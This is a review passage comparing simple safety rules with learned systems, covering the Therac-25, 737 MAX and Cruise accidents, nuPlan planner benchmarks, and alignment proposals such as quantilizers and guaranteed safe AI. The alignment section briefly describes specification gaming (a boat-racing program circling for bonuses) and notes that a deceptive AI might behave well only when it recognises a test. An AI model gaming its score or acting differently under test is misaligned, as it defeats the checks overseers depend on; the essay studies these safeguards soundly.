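The error blew fuses on machines with the hardware safeguards and killed people on machines without them. Accidents rarely come this close to a controlled comparison. This is stronger evidence than Volvo's simulation because both outcomes happened on real machines.

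The missing interlock was only one of several problems. A single person had written the software, AECL's safety analysis had left out programming errors, and the company told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming a software error alone. They add that fixing each error would not have made the machine safe, since "there will always be another bug". That is also the best argument for the interlock, which works without anyone having to find the bug first. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and managed the software is incomplete.

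The Therac-25 supports the adoption claim better than Tempe does, because AECL's previous machine had hardware safeguards and the company chose to leave some of them out. Leveson and Turner thought that companies were increasingly omitting such safeguards to save money, or because they trusted software more than hardware. Only the second reason amounts to undervaluing the rule, and it is unclear which mattered more at AECL. The software was also written by hand, so the case is about trust in complicated programs rather than in learning. AECL added hardware safeguards after a recall in 1987. But Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have.

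### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It followed a simple rule: if a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a sensor measured too high an angle, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

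The rule depended on one sensor being right. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, until the crew no longer fully countered it. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read 59° higher than the right, and 157 people died.

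Boeing expected pilots to recognise a false activation and correct it immediately, according to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* puts the assumed response time at three seconds, in line with official guidance. Based on this assumption, Boeing classified a false activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

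Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond in a flight simulator, but it moved the tail directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator had one problem to recognise, while the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews had several at once.

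On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They noticed that something was moving the tail, cut the power to the motor that moved it and landed safely. Cutting the power could therefore work as a defence, but it depended on the crew working out what was wrong. According to the NTSB, even this crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

The repair added more simple rules. Air101 (2019) reports testimony by the deputy head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the revised MCAS would use both sensors and would not operate if their readings differed by 5.5° or more. It would also act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. On both fatal flights the readings differed by far more than 5.5°, so this check would have kept MCAS from acting.

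Learned systems can receive false readings too, so the 737 MAX is therefore a poor argument for replacing simple rules with them. It does give strong reason not to trust a rule just because it is short. Anyone could have read MCAS's instructions and found them reasonable. The danger came from the sensor, the repeated activations and the consequences of the rule acting by mistake. A car that brakes for a shadow usually just stops, but pushing an airliner's nose down soon after take-off is dangerous unless the aircraft needs it. The engineers who built Auto GCAS for fighter aircraft dealt with this risk by making "do no harm" their first priority.

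As with the Therac-25, investigators found several causes. Indonesia's final report named nine contributing factors, including reliance on one sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also blamed a lack of openness at Boeing and weak FAA oversight.

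### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi was following a rule to get out of traffic after certain collisions and come to a stable stop, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. This makes sense after a minor bump, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or cause another crash. Cruise's taxis had already angered the public by blocking streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced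 the design.

The rule relied on the assumptions that the software could identify the type of collision and that nobody was under the car, and both were false. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The woman was so close to the car that its bodywork hid much of her from the laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person.

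A cruder safeguard ended the dragging. Her body held the car back, one of the wheels spun, and the software detected the slip and stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software only had to detect that the car was not moving as it should, which it could do without recognising a person.

Cruise could also have chosen a more conservative rule, such as staying still until a person had checked the scene. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind, even if it holds up traffic. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Cruise later recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes the company's description of the defect, that a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

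Learned prediction also played a part. Earlier, the woman had walked through the taxi's lane on a crosswalk ahead. The taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in the lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but she then stopped in the next lane, where the other car hit her. California law tells drivers to take care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A taxi that followed this rule would probably have been going more slowly, or been further away, when she landed in front of it. Braking as soon as she re-entered its lane would have avoided the impact. The crash therefore supports at least two simple rules, slowing for pedestrians in crosswalks and braking when someone enters the lane, although it is evidence against another.

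These details come from reports with a conflict of interest. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main report, has Cruise and General Motors as clients. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. That makes the admissions in them, such as that the camera had the woman's legs in view, more credible than the excuses.

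### What a case report can show

Accident investigations are good at establishing how a missing or faulty safeguard led to harm, often to a fraction of a second. Investigators can then test the explanation by changing one thing, as Volvo did when it simulated the Tempe crash with automatic emergency braking turned on. One well-documented case can also refute a general claim, as the 737 MAX accidents refuted the claim that a rule is safe because it is simple.

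Investigators cannot tell from a few accidents how often a rule helps or harms, because they usually start with something that went wrong. Suppose a rule prevents 99 deaths and causes one. They would probably write a long report about the death it caused and nothing about the 99 it prevented, and someone who read only accident reports would conclude that the rule was dangerous.

A missing safeguard can go unnoticed in the same way. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and for most of that time, leaving automatic emergency braking off would have looked harmless. The Lion Air crew who landed safely reported the warnings they had seen to an engineer, but the aircraft took off again with the same fault.

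A safeguard that works can hide the danger it protects against. The Therac-20's circuits had prevented overdoses for years, but its users saw only blown fuses. Nobody traced the blown fuses to a software error until the same error had killed patients on the Therac-25. If someone had investigated the fuses, AECL might have learned that its software was dangerous and that the old safeguards were worth keeping.

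Measuring how often a safety rule prevents accidents requires a record of the times it intervened and nothing bad happened. The US Air Force can compile one for its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) from flight recordings. The record must also include unnecessary interventions, since a rule that prevents one crash in a million journeys may still be bad if it causes two.

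## Benchmark comparisons of rules and learned systems

A simulator records every outcome, including the journeys on which nothing went wrong, which accident reports leave out. It also lets researchers test a rule and a learned system in exactly the same scene. In a 2023 simulator comparison for self-driving cars, a formula more than twenty years old scored higher than every learned planner tested.

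### nuPlan and the car-following formula

The group used nuPlan, a benchmark from the self-driving company Motional. It draws on 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). In each closed-loop test, the planner controls the car in a recorded scene for 15 seconds. In the non-reactive version, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In the reactive version, the other cars adjust their speed to the traffic ahead.

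nuPlan scores the planner in each scene on time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2), and takes the weighted average. This scene score is set to zero if the car leaves the road or makes too little progress, and is halved or set to zero if the car causes a collision. The final score, out of 100, is the average over all scenes.

This score does not measure safety. A planner that drives perfectly in 80 of 100 scenes and has a serious crash in the other 20 scores 80. A planner that never crashes also scores 80 if it gets 0.36 for progress and full marks for everything else.

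The old formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which physicists published in 2000 to simulate traffic. It sets the car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the car in front:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\,]$$

In this formula, a is the highest acceleration, v₀ the target speed and s* a safety margin. The exponent δ controls how the acceleration fades as the car approaches its target speed. Suppose a is 1 m/s², v₀ is 15 m/s, s* is 20 metres and δ is 4. At 10 m/s with a 40-metre gap, the car accelerates at about 0.55 m/s². With a 20-metre gap it slows by 0.2 m/s², and with a 10-metre gap it brakes at 3.2 m/s². The formula is about as short as the one for the RSS following distance, but in these tests it came with no proof that the car can always stop in time.

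Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran IDM and three learned planners through 1,118 nuPlan scenes. On the reactive test, IDM scored 77, and the learned planners scored 72, 55 and 50.

They then built a better planner, PDM-Closed, on top of IDM. They had noticed that any single target speed made the car too aggressive in some scenes and too slow in others, so PDM-Closed tries several. It first finds the centre line of the lanes along its route and predicts that everything else on the road will keep its current speed and direction. It then applies IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the centre line and lines one metre to either side, which gives 15 proposals. PDM-Closed simulates each proposal for four seconds, scores it for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and follows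 the best. If even the best would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

For example, if a van is parked partly in the lane, the proposals that follow the centre line at high speed would hit it and score badly. A proposal that moves a metre to the left may get past, but if a car is coming the other way, a slow proposal may score best.

PDM-Closed scored 92 on the reactive test and 93 on the non-reactive one. No single part explains its improvement over IDM. Its score fell to 86 without the predictions, 88 with only one target speed, and 89 without the sideways shifts.

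A hybrid version of PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The challenge averaged the two closed-loop scores with a third score, for predicting where the human driver had gone over the next eight seconds. PDM-Closed scored only 42 on this prediction, so Dauner and colleagues added a neural network that corrects the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car uses only the first two seconds of the path to steer and brake, so the rules still control all the driving. The network raised the third score to 84 and the average from about 76 to 90. The teams in second and third place scored 87 and 85, so the hybrid would probably not have won without the network.

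### Objections to the result

In the reactive test, IDM also controls the other cars. Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that this may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage, because the traffic matches the planner's assumptions. This cannot fully explain IDM's lead, because IDM also beat the best learned planner, 76 to 73, when the other cars replayed their recorded movements.

The scores of human drivers show how artificial the reactive traffic is. A replay of the human's recorded driving scored 94 in the non-reactive test but only 80 in the reactive one, because a recording can't respond when the other cars do something new. PDM-Closed's score of 92 in the reactive test is therefore no evidence that it drives better than people.

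PDM-Closed also chooses its path with a scoring function very similar to nuPlan's own, which may give it an advantage. Look's textbook planners use their own criteria, and the best of them scored 90.0 on the non-reactive test and 90.4 on the reactive one, against 92.8 and 92.1 for PDM-Closed. If the similar scoring function explains that difference, it adds two or three points. IDM by itself does not score its options at all, and it had already beaten the learned planners.

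A more serious problem is that nuPlan gives the planner a detailed map and the exact position of every object. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested a learned planner, UrbanDriver, with errors in the size and position of the objects it received. Its reactive score fell only from 67 to 64, but the errors did not include missing a car altogether.

Dauner and colleagues also acknowledge that PDM-Closed never changes lanes. They expected rule-based planners to be hard to use on real roads, where others had already demonstrated learned planners.

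### How the scores changed by 2026

Learned planners have since caught up on ordinary nuPlan scenes. The table adds results from Look and from two studies described below. Test14-hard is a set of 272 difficult scenes.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes, non-reactive | Ordinary scenes, reactive | Test14-hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 | 62 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 | 75 |
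| RAD | Rules, plus recorded paths | – | – | 81 |
| PlanCNN, best learned planner of 2023 | Learned | 73 | 72 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 90 | 83 | 69 |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and error | 91 | 91 | – |
| Plan-R1 | Learned, with rule-based rewards | 89 | 88 | 77 |
| R²LPL | Learned, practised on the test scenes | 91 | 85 | 78 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, then corrected by rules | 94 | 93 | 82 |

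In 2023 the rule-based planner PDM-Closed was 20 points ahead of the best learned planner on the reactive test. By 2025 CaRL, a learned planner, was within two points of it. A hybrid that generates paths with a neural network and refines them with hand-written rules has the highest scores in the table.

PDM-Closed looks weak on the difficult scenes partly because researchers selected scenes in which it fails, as Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAD-LAD*. Their planner, RAD, fixes some of PDM-Closed's design limits. It can change lanes, searches for a new route at every step, and favors paths that end nearer its destination. These changes raised the score from 75.2 to 80.5, so many "hard" scenes apparently required only a lane change. On InterPlan, a benchmark with extra obstacles and blocked lanes, RAD scored 72, PDM-Closed 42 and Ghosh and colleagues' learned planner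 40.

RAD is more complex than PDM-Closed, and it also tries out typical paths taken from recordings of human drivers. When something blocks the way, it reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side or off the marked road. A human driver would often drive there too to get past a parked lorry, but it means some of RAD's extra points come from being less cautious.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use R²LPL to show how quickly a learned planner can improve. They let a mediocre planner drive, looked for risky moments when a better choice was still available, and searched a library of 4,096 paths for that choice. The planner then trained on these corrections. After five rounds, its non-reactive score on the difficult scenes had risen from 60.7 to 83.5.

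Gong and colleagues tested the planner on the same scenes it had trained on. Training it on the human recordings of those scenes raised the score by only 0.1, so it had not just memorised what the humans did. Still, the test does not show how well it would do in scenes it had never seen. They also left out planners that depend heavily on rules, to isolate what the network had learned. That is a fair reason, but it means their results omit RAD and the refined Diffusion Planner, which both score higher on the reactive version.

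Their round-by-round figures also show that a driving score can rise while safety falls. Between the third and fifth rounds, the car made more progress but crashed slightly more often. Its total score rose from 80.7 to 83.5, while its score for avoiding collisions fell from 94.9 to 93.2.

To address the complaint about artificial traffic, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars nearest the planner with cars controlled by a neural network trained to drive like humans. The other cars replay their recorded movements.

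| Driver | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Difficult scenes, IDM traffic | Difficult scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The human recordings gained 17 to 18 points, which suggests that the old traffic penalised normal driving. PDM-Closed lost one point on the random scenes and stayed ahead of every other planner, but it lost eight on the difficult scenes and fell behind Diffusion Planner. The new traffic may have the opposite bias and favour the learned planners, because it and most of them imitate human recordings, just as IDM traffic matched the assumptions of an IDM planner.

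Peng and colleagues also report how often each planner avoided a major failure, such as a severe collision, leaving the road or getting stuck. This measures safety more directly than the total score does, though getting stuck is not usually dangerous. PDM-Closed avoided major failures in 95.4% of random scenes and 80.9% of difficult ones, and Diffusion Planner in 93.6% and 84.2%. Each set has fewer than 300 scenes, so the planners differ by about five random scenes and nine difficult ones. Even the lowest failure rate here, about one scene in twenty, would be unacceptable on a real road.

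### Textbook planners with a learned model's perception

Look's November 2026 study is the best answer to the objection about perfect perception. Look kept the perception of the end-to-end model UniAD, errors included, and replaced only its planner. Each of the sixteen replacements paired one of four textbook pathfinding methods with one of four methods for choosing the speed and exact course. Look tuned them only on other data, then tested them without a detailed map in 436 scenes in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator.

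Nine of the sixteen hand-written planners scored higher than UniAD's planner, six of them by more than two standard errors. Seven scored lower, two of them by more than two standard errors. The best planner scored 41.8 and UniAD's scored 32.0. The average of all sixteen was 33.5, so picking one at random would have gained only about 1.5 points on average. The top scorer was not the best on nuPlan, where it scored 81.6 on ordinary scenes and another of the sixteen scored 90.0. Hand-written planning can beat this learned planner, but only with the right combination, and engineers might not know in advance which one that is.

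The size of the gain depended on what the other car was doing.

| Other car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Driving the same way | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Steering at the planner's car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

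UniAD's planner hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenes, and the best textbook planner hit one in 13. A short rule ought to prevent this kind of crash. Look notes that in an earlier benchmark, NeuroNCAP, a simple braking rule using UniAD's detections scored higher than UniAD's planner. When another car steered at the planner's car, UniAD did not predict this, and checking a path against a wrong forecast does not help.

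The best textbook planner started more slowly, but extra caution does not explain its gain. Its advantage was largest (14.6 points) in scenes where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, and smallest (4.0 points) where the textbook planner was much slower.

Replacing the planner also did not prevent most of the crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 scenes. Using the same perception, the textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those scenes (17%) and hit a car in 131. The cause may have been poor perception, poor planning or a situation that no planner could have escaped. Look did not run a test with perfect perception, which would help distinguish these causes.

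A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes, three points more than the best textbook planner. It did better in the easy and medium scenes, but the textbook planner did better in the hard ones, by 34.8 to 30.6. WA-JEPA uses its own perception, so the difference may come from better perception rather than better planning. Nobody has yet tested a textbook planner using WA-JEPA's perception.

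The best planner in this study is also much more complex than a simple rule. It searches for a path that a car can physically follow, then smooths it with a numerical solver started from several initial guesses. An engineer can inspect each step, but the planner can't be written in a few lines. Like IDM and PDM-Closed, it has no proof of safety, and HUGSIM does not deduct points for driving in the oncoming lane.

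### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into AI systems. This helps at first, he wrote, but general methods, namely search and learning, overtake those systems as computers get faster. He drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, hand-written planners' lead is temporary, and researchers can safely ignore it.

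The nuPlan scores fit Sutton's prediction fairly well. The best score for a purely learned planner on ordinary reactive scenes rose from 72 to 91 in about two years, while PDM-Closed stayed at 92. In Look's list of HUGSIM results, the learned planner DriveZero rose from 42.6 to 48.7 when its developers trained it with additional simulated data. Sutton also expected human knowledge to win early on, so IDM's win in 2023 doesn't contradict his prediction.

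But these results do not isolate the effect of more computing. Gong and colleagues trained their original planner on four consumer graphics cards, and its later 23-point gain came from a better way of choosing what to learn. PDM-Closed also scored so high on nuPlan that other planners had little room to improve on it, since even a replay of the human driver scores only 94.

PDM-Closed also relies on more than human knowledge. It adds to IDM a search through 15 possible futures, which raised the score from 77 to 92 and increased computing time from 27 to 91 milliseconds per decision. By Sutton's own definition, that improvement came largely from a general method. Hand-written rules are also now used to train learned planners. Plan-R1, for example, learns from rewards that rules calculate. These rules define good driving and the network learns how to achieve it, much as a specification defines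 what a proof must show. Learning may replace the rules for how to drive long before it replaces the rules that define a crash.

Even if learned planners always beat rule-based ones on driving score, a high score does not guarantee safety. A planner that averages 95 may still fail in a way that nobody foresaw, and a short check on its output can prevent some of those failures without replacing the planner. Higher scores for learned planners also would not justify leaving rule-based planners out of comparisons. Dauner and colleagues found that most work on learned planners compared them only with other learned planners. Anyone who did that in 2023 could have presented a score of 72 as the state of the art when a formula from 2000 scored 77.

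### Provably safe reinforcement learning

In robotics, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares methods that come with a proof of safety. The systems learn by trial and error while a safety check examines every action. The check may reject a safe action, but it never approves an unsafe one. The paper sorts existing methods by what happens to an action that fails the check.

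Suppose a drone can tilt up to 10 degrees either way, but the check can currently verify only tilts between −10 and −4 degrees. The learning system selects a tilt of +3 degrees.

- **Replacement** discards the action and uses a safe one instead, either a random tilt between −10 and −4 or whatever a trusted fallback would do.
- **Projection** uses the nearest safe action, −4 degrees. This is how a safety filter works.
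- **Masking** lets the system choose only between −10 and −4 degrees in the first place.

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), using five learning algorithms. Every method kept the system safe throughout, as expected from the proofs. Replacement performed best on average, although it is comparatively simple to build. Projection did not preserve performance better than replacement on these tasks, even though it stays closer to the system's original choice of action.

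Results improved further when the system lost some reward each time the check intervened. This fits Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment, where the controller learned more from penalties than from having its actions replaced. Engineers can combine the two, using the check to prevent harm during training and the penalty to train the system not to depend on the check.

Both tasks are small, with dynamics that engineers can write down. The proof requires a model that covers everything the real machine might do, so these methods do not apply where nobody has such a model, as in city traffic. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often weaken the specification there, as RSS does, so that a crash someone else causes does not count as a violation.

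### Missing baselines in security and science

Security researchers, like driving researchers, have left out simple comparisons. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences over ten years for ten common machine learning mistakes, and found at least three in every paper. One of the ten is an inappropriate baseline, which means testing a new method against too few alternatives or only against very similar ones.

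An unnecessarily complex security detector wastes computing time, and Arp and colleagues point out that it is also more likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data and gives attackers more to attack. For instance, a detector may learn that most attacks in its data came from one part of a network and flag that part instead of the attacks. Arp and colleagues recommend testing simple models alongside complex ones and checking whether the problem needs learning at all. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading their list of mistakes before designing an experiment.

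Software engineering has similar cases. *Can AI be Easy?* (Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly, 2026) presents a toolkit of fewer than 1,000 lines for problems such as choosing a program's settings. On 20 benchmarks, a search method from 1983 matched or outperformed more elaborate alternatives. A 30-line filter for finding relevant papers matched a more complex tool on three collections with about a third of the labelled examples, but found fewer of the relevant papers on a fourth. Menzies and colleagues restrict their claim to tabular data and exclude safety-critical certification, for which they consider formal methods the right tool.

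People who set out to defend simple methods may pick problems that suit them. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, reduced this risk by choosing their problems before running any baseline. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had presented a new deep learning method. For each task, they asked an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to write a reasonable baseline that could run on an ordinary processor within 30 minutes. They then measured how much of the published method's advantage the baseline recovered:

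$$\text{strength} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep learning}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

Each M is a score on the task, and the trivial predictor could be one that always gives the most common answer. This is the same ratio as the share of achievable safety and the one used in Hand's comparison of classifiers.

The median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks. Strength fell below 50% on six tasks, all of which involved raw data such as genetic sequences or atomic positions. Hand's 2006 result has therefore held up surprisingly well in the era of deep learning, at least for the typical task.

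Some of these baselines are not very simple. About 30% of the scripts used a neural-network library, and more than half used large collections of decision trees. The AI model often had access to the published score while it worked, and its training data may have included the papers. About one attempt in eight produced no usable result, and counting those attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6%.

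As with Hand's figures, a baseline can achieve a high share of the deep learning method's improvement over guessing and still make many more errors. If guessing is right 50% of the time and the deep learning method 99%, a baseline with a strength of 95.5% is right 96.8% of the time, so it makes more than three times as many errors as the deep learning method.

A baseline's strength on the same measure depends on which learned system it is compared with. In Karnchanachari and colleagues' reactive test, a trivial planner that drove straight ahead at constant speed scored 37, UrbanDriver 67 and IDM 76. IDM's strength against UrbanDriver was 39/30, or 130%. Against CaRL, which scored 91 on a slightly different set of scenes, it would be 39/54, or about 72%.

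## Guarantees proposed for AI alignment

Alignment researchers want AI systems to act as intended even when people cannot check everything the systems do. They also look for ways to limit the damage when a system does not act as intended.

A driver can measure the gap to the car ahead, calculate the minimum safe gap and brake when the gap is smaller. It is much less clear what to measure for an AI system told to make money on the stock market. The system might cause a market crash, and nobody has a formula for how close it is to doing so. Researchers have tried to address this problem by keeping a system close to behaviour people already trust, proving things about its effects in a model of the world, and restricting what it can reach.

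### Quantilizers

An AI system that always picks the highest-scoring action will exploit any mistake in the score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a program playing a boat-racing game that drove in a small circle to hit the same bonus repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer design. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a careful person is to take it. It then ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks from these at random.

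Let D(a) be the base's probability of taking action a. The quantilizer never takes the actions it discarded, and it takes each of the others with a probability of at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

$$\text{expected harm} \le \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q} \times \text{the base's expected harm}$$

With q = 0.05 and a base that causes a disaster once in 1,000 actions, the chance of disaster is at most 0.001/0.05, or 2%. For example, if ten of 10,000 equally likely actions are disastrous, the quantilizer picks at random from the 500 that score best. In the worst case, all ten disasters are among those 500, so the chance of picking one is 10/500. A system that always took the top-scoring action could pick a disaster every time.

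Nobody has to know which ten actions are disastrous, or even what the disaster would be. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best strategy that keeps harm within this limit.

The same guarantee holds for a common practice with language models, in which a developer generates 20 answers, scores them and keeps the best. An answer can be kept only if it is among the 20, so this makes each answer at most 20 times as likely as it would be if the model generated only one. Expected harm is therefore also at most 20 times as high.

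The bound is useful only if the base is already fairly safe. If the base causes a disaster once in 20 actions, the limit for q = 0.05 is 100%, so it rules nothing out. Someone also has to estimate the base's harm, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to do that and how to choose an acceptable risk. Testing has the same limits here as it does for cars. To show with 95% confidence that the base causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion actions, a developer would need about three billion actions without one.

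The assumption that harm is never negative also matters. Suppose the base's actions have benefits that the score leaves out, as well as harms. The two may nearly cancel on average even though a few actions are terrible. Carey extends the bound to this case. If the unscored benefit of an action is at most m, and the base's unscored harm minus benefit averages at most k, the quantilizer's average is at most

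$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,m$$

For k = 0.001 and q = 0.05, allowing a benefit of 0.01 raises the limit from 0.02 to 0.21. If the benefits can be unlimited, the quantilizer has no guarantee.

Long tasks are harder still because the limits on each action add up, and 50 actions with a 2% limit each have a combined limit of 100%. Harm that comes from a combination of actions is even harder to limit, because three particular actions in a row can become 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, times as likely. A harmful three-step plan that the base would follow once in 100,000 tries could then happen 8% of the time. The system could instead choose among whole plans, which brings the factor back to 20, but it would then improve on the base only about as much as writing out 20 complete plans and keeping the best.

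Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning often use a looser limit. They penalise the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, as measured by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model's choices have become. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a KL divergence of at most 3.0 from its base. A model required only to stay within 3.0 could raise the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to about 53%, because the penalty limits the average change rather than the largest one.

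The earlier version is also only an imitation of people, and it may be uncertain what they would do in an unfamiliar situation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to such an imitation is a weaker constraint than staying close to the people. It proposes a "pessimistic" imitator, which declines to act and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the imitator is set to be cautious enough, staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to the people, but somebody may always have to be available to help.

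Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car had to drive over a hill to a finish line but scored points for being as far to the right as possible. In all three games, a system trained to maximise the flawed score did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. One quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in a game about hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave them a guarantee.

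### Guaranteed safe AI

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution and requires no description of the harm, whereas a more ambitious programme, guaranteed safe AI, would describe the harm and prove that it won't happen. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides this programme into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the model.

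Suppose an AI system fills a water tank, and the specification requires the water to stay below 5 metres. The water is at 3 metres, and the system proposes to open the inlet for 40 minutes. In the world model, the level rises by at most 4 centimetres a minute, so the system attaches a short proof that the water will reach no more than 4.6 metres. The verifier checks the arithmetic and opens the inlet. As in the Simplex architecture, nobody has to understand how the system came up with its proposal. The tank may still overflow if the valve sticks open, because the world model is based on the assumption that the valve will close.

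In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using such checks far more widely. In one example, terrorists ask an AI system to design a deadly virus. Under the proposal, the design software, the computer chips and the machine that makes the DNA would each require a proof of safety before working.

The case for proofs is strongest where somebody is trying to cause harm, because an attacker may find the one request that works even after a tester has tried a million without success. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a deceptive AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during the test.

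Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to predict what it does in a human body over months or years. In 2022 a leading simulation of a single, deliberately minimal cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The prediction would also require the body's initial state. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that even a perfect model of physics would not provide that state, and proposes to infer it from data with cautious allowances for error.

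Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers routinely turn such laws into simpler design rules. This is a good answer for bridges and chips, where engineers choose the materials and can add safety margins, but not for viruses, because nobody has a design rule for what makes a virus contagious.

His better reply is that a biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences, and a verified gatekeeper would stop the DNA machine from making anything else. This removes most of the modelling problem, because the machine only has to check whether a sequence is on the list and doesn't have to predict its effects. But the goal in the 2023 paper was designs that are "provably safe for humans", and the gatekeeper proves only that a sequence is on the list. The board could make a mistake, somebody might join harmless pieces into a harmful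 whole, and researchers would have to wait for approval of anything new. The most practical form of the programme is therefore a simple, conservative rule with a proof that the machine follows it.

A proof about a design also does not show that the machine in the laboratory matches it. Someone may have altered the machine, and a person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell which program is answering. Omohundro proposes tamper-resistant hardware, though he acknowledges that proofs against physical attack go beyond today's common practice.

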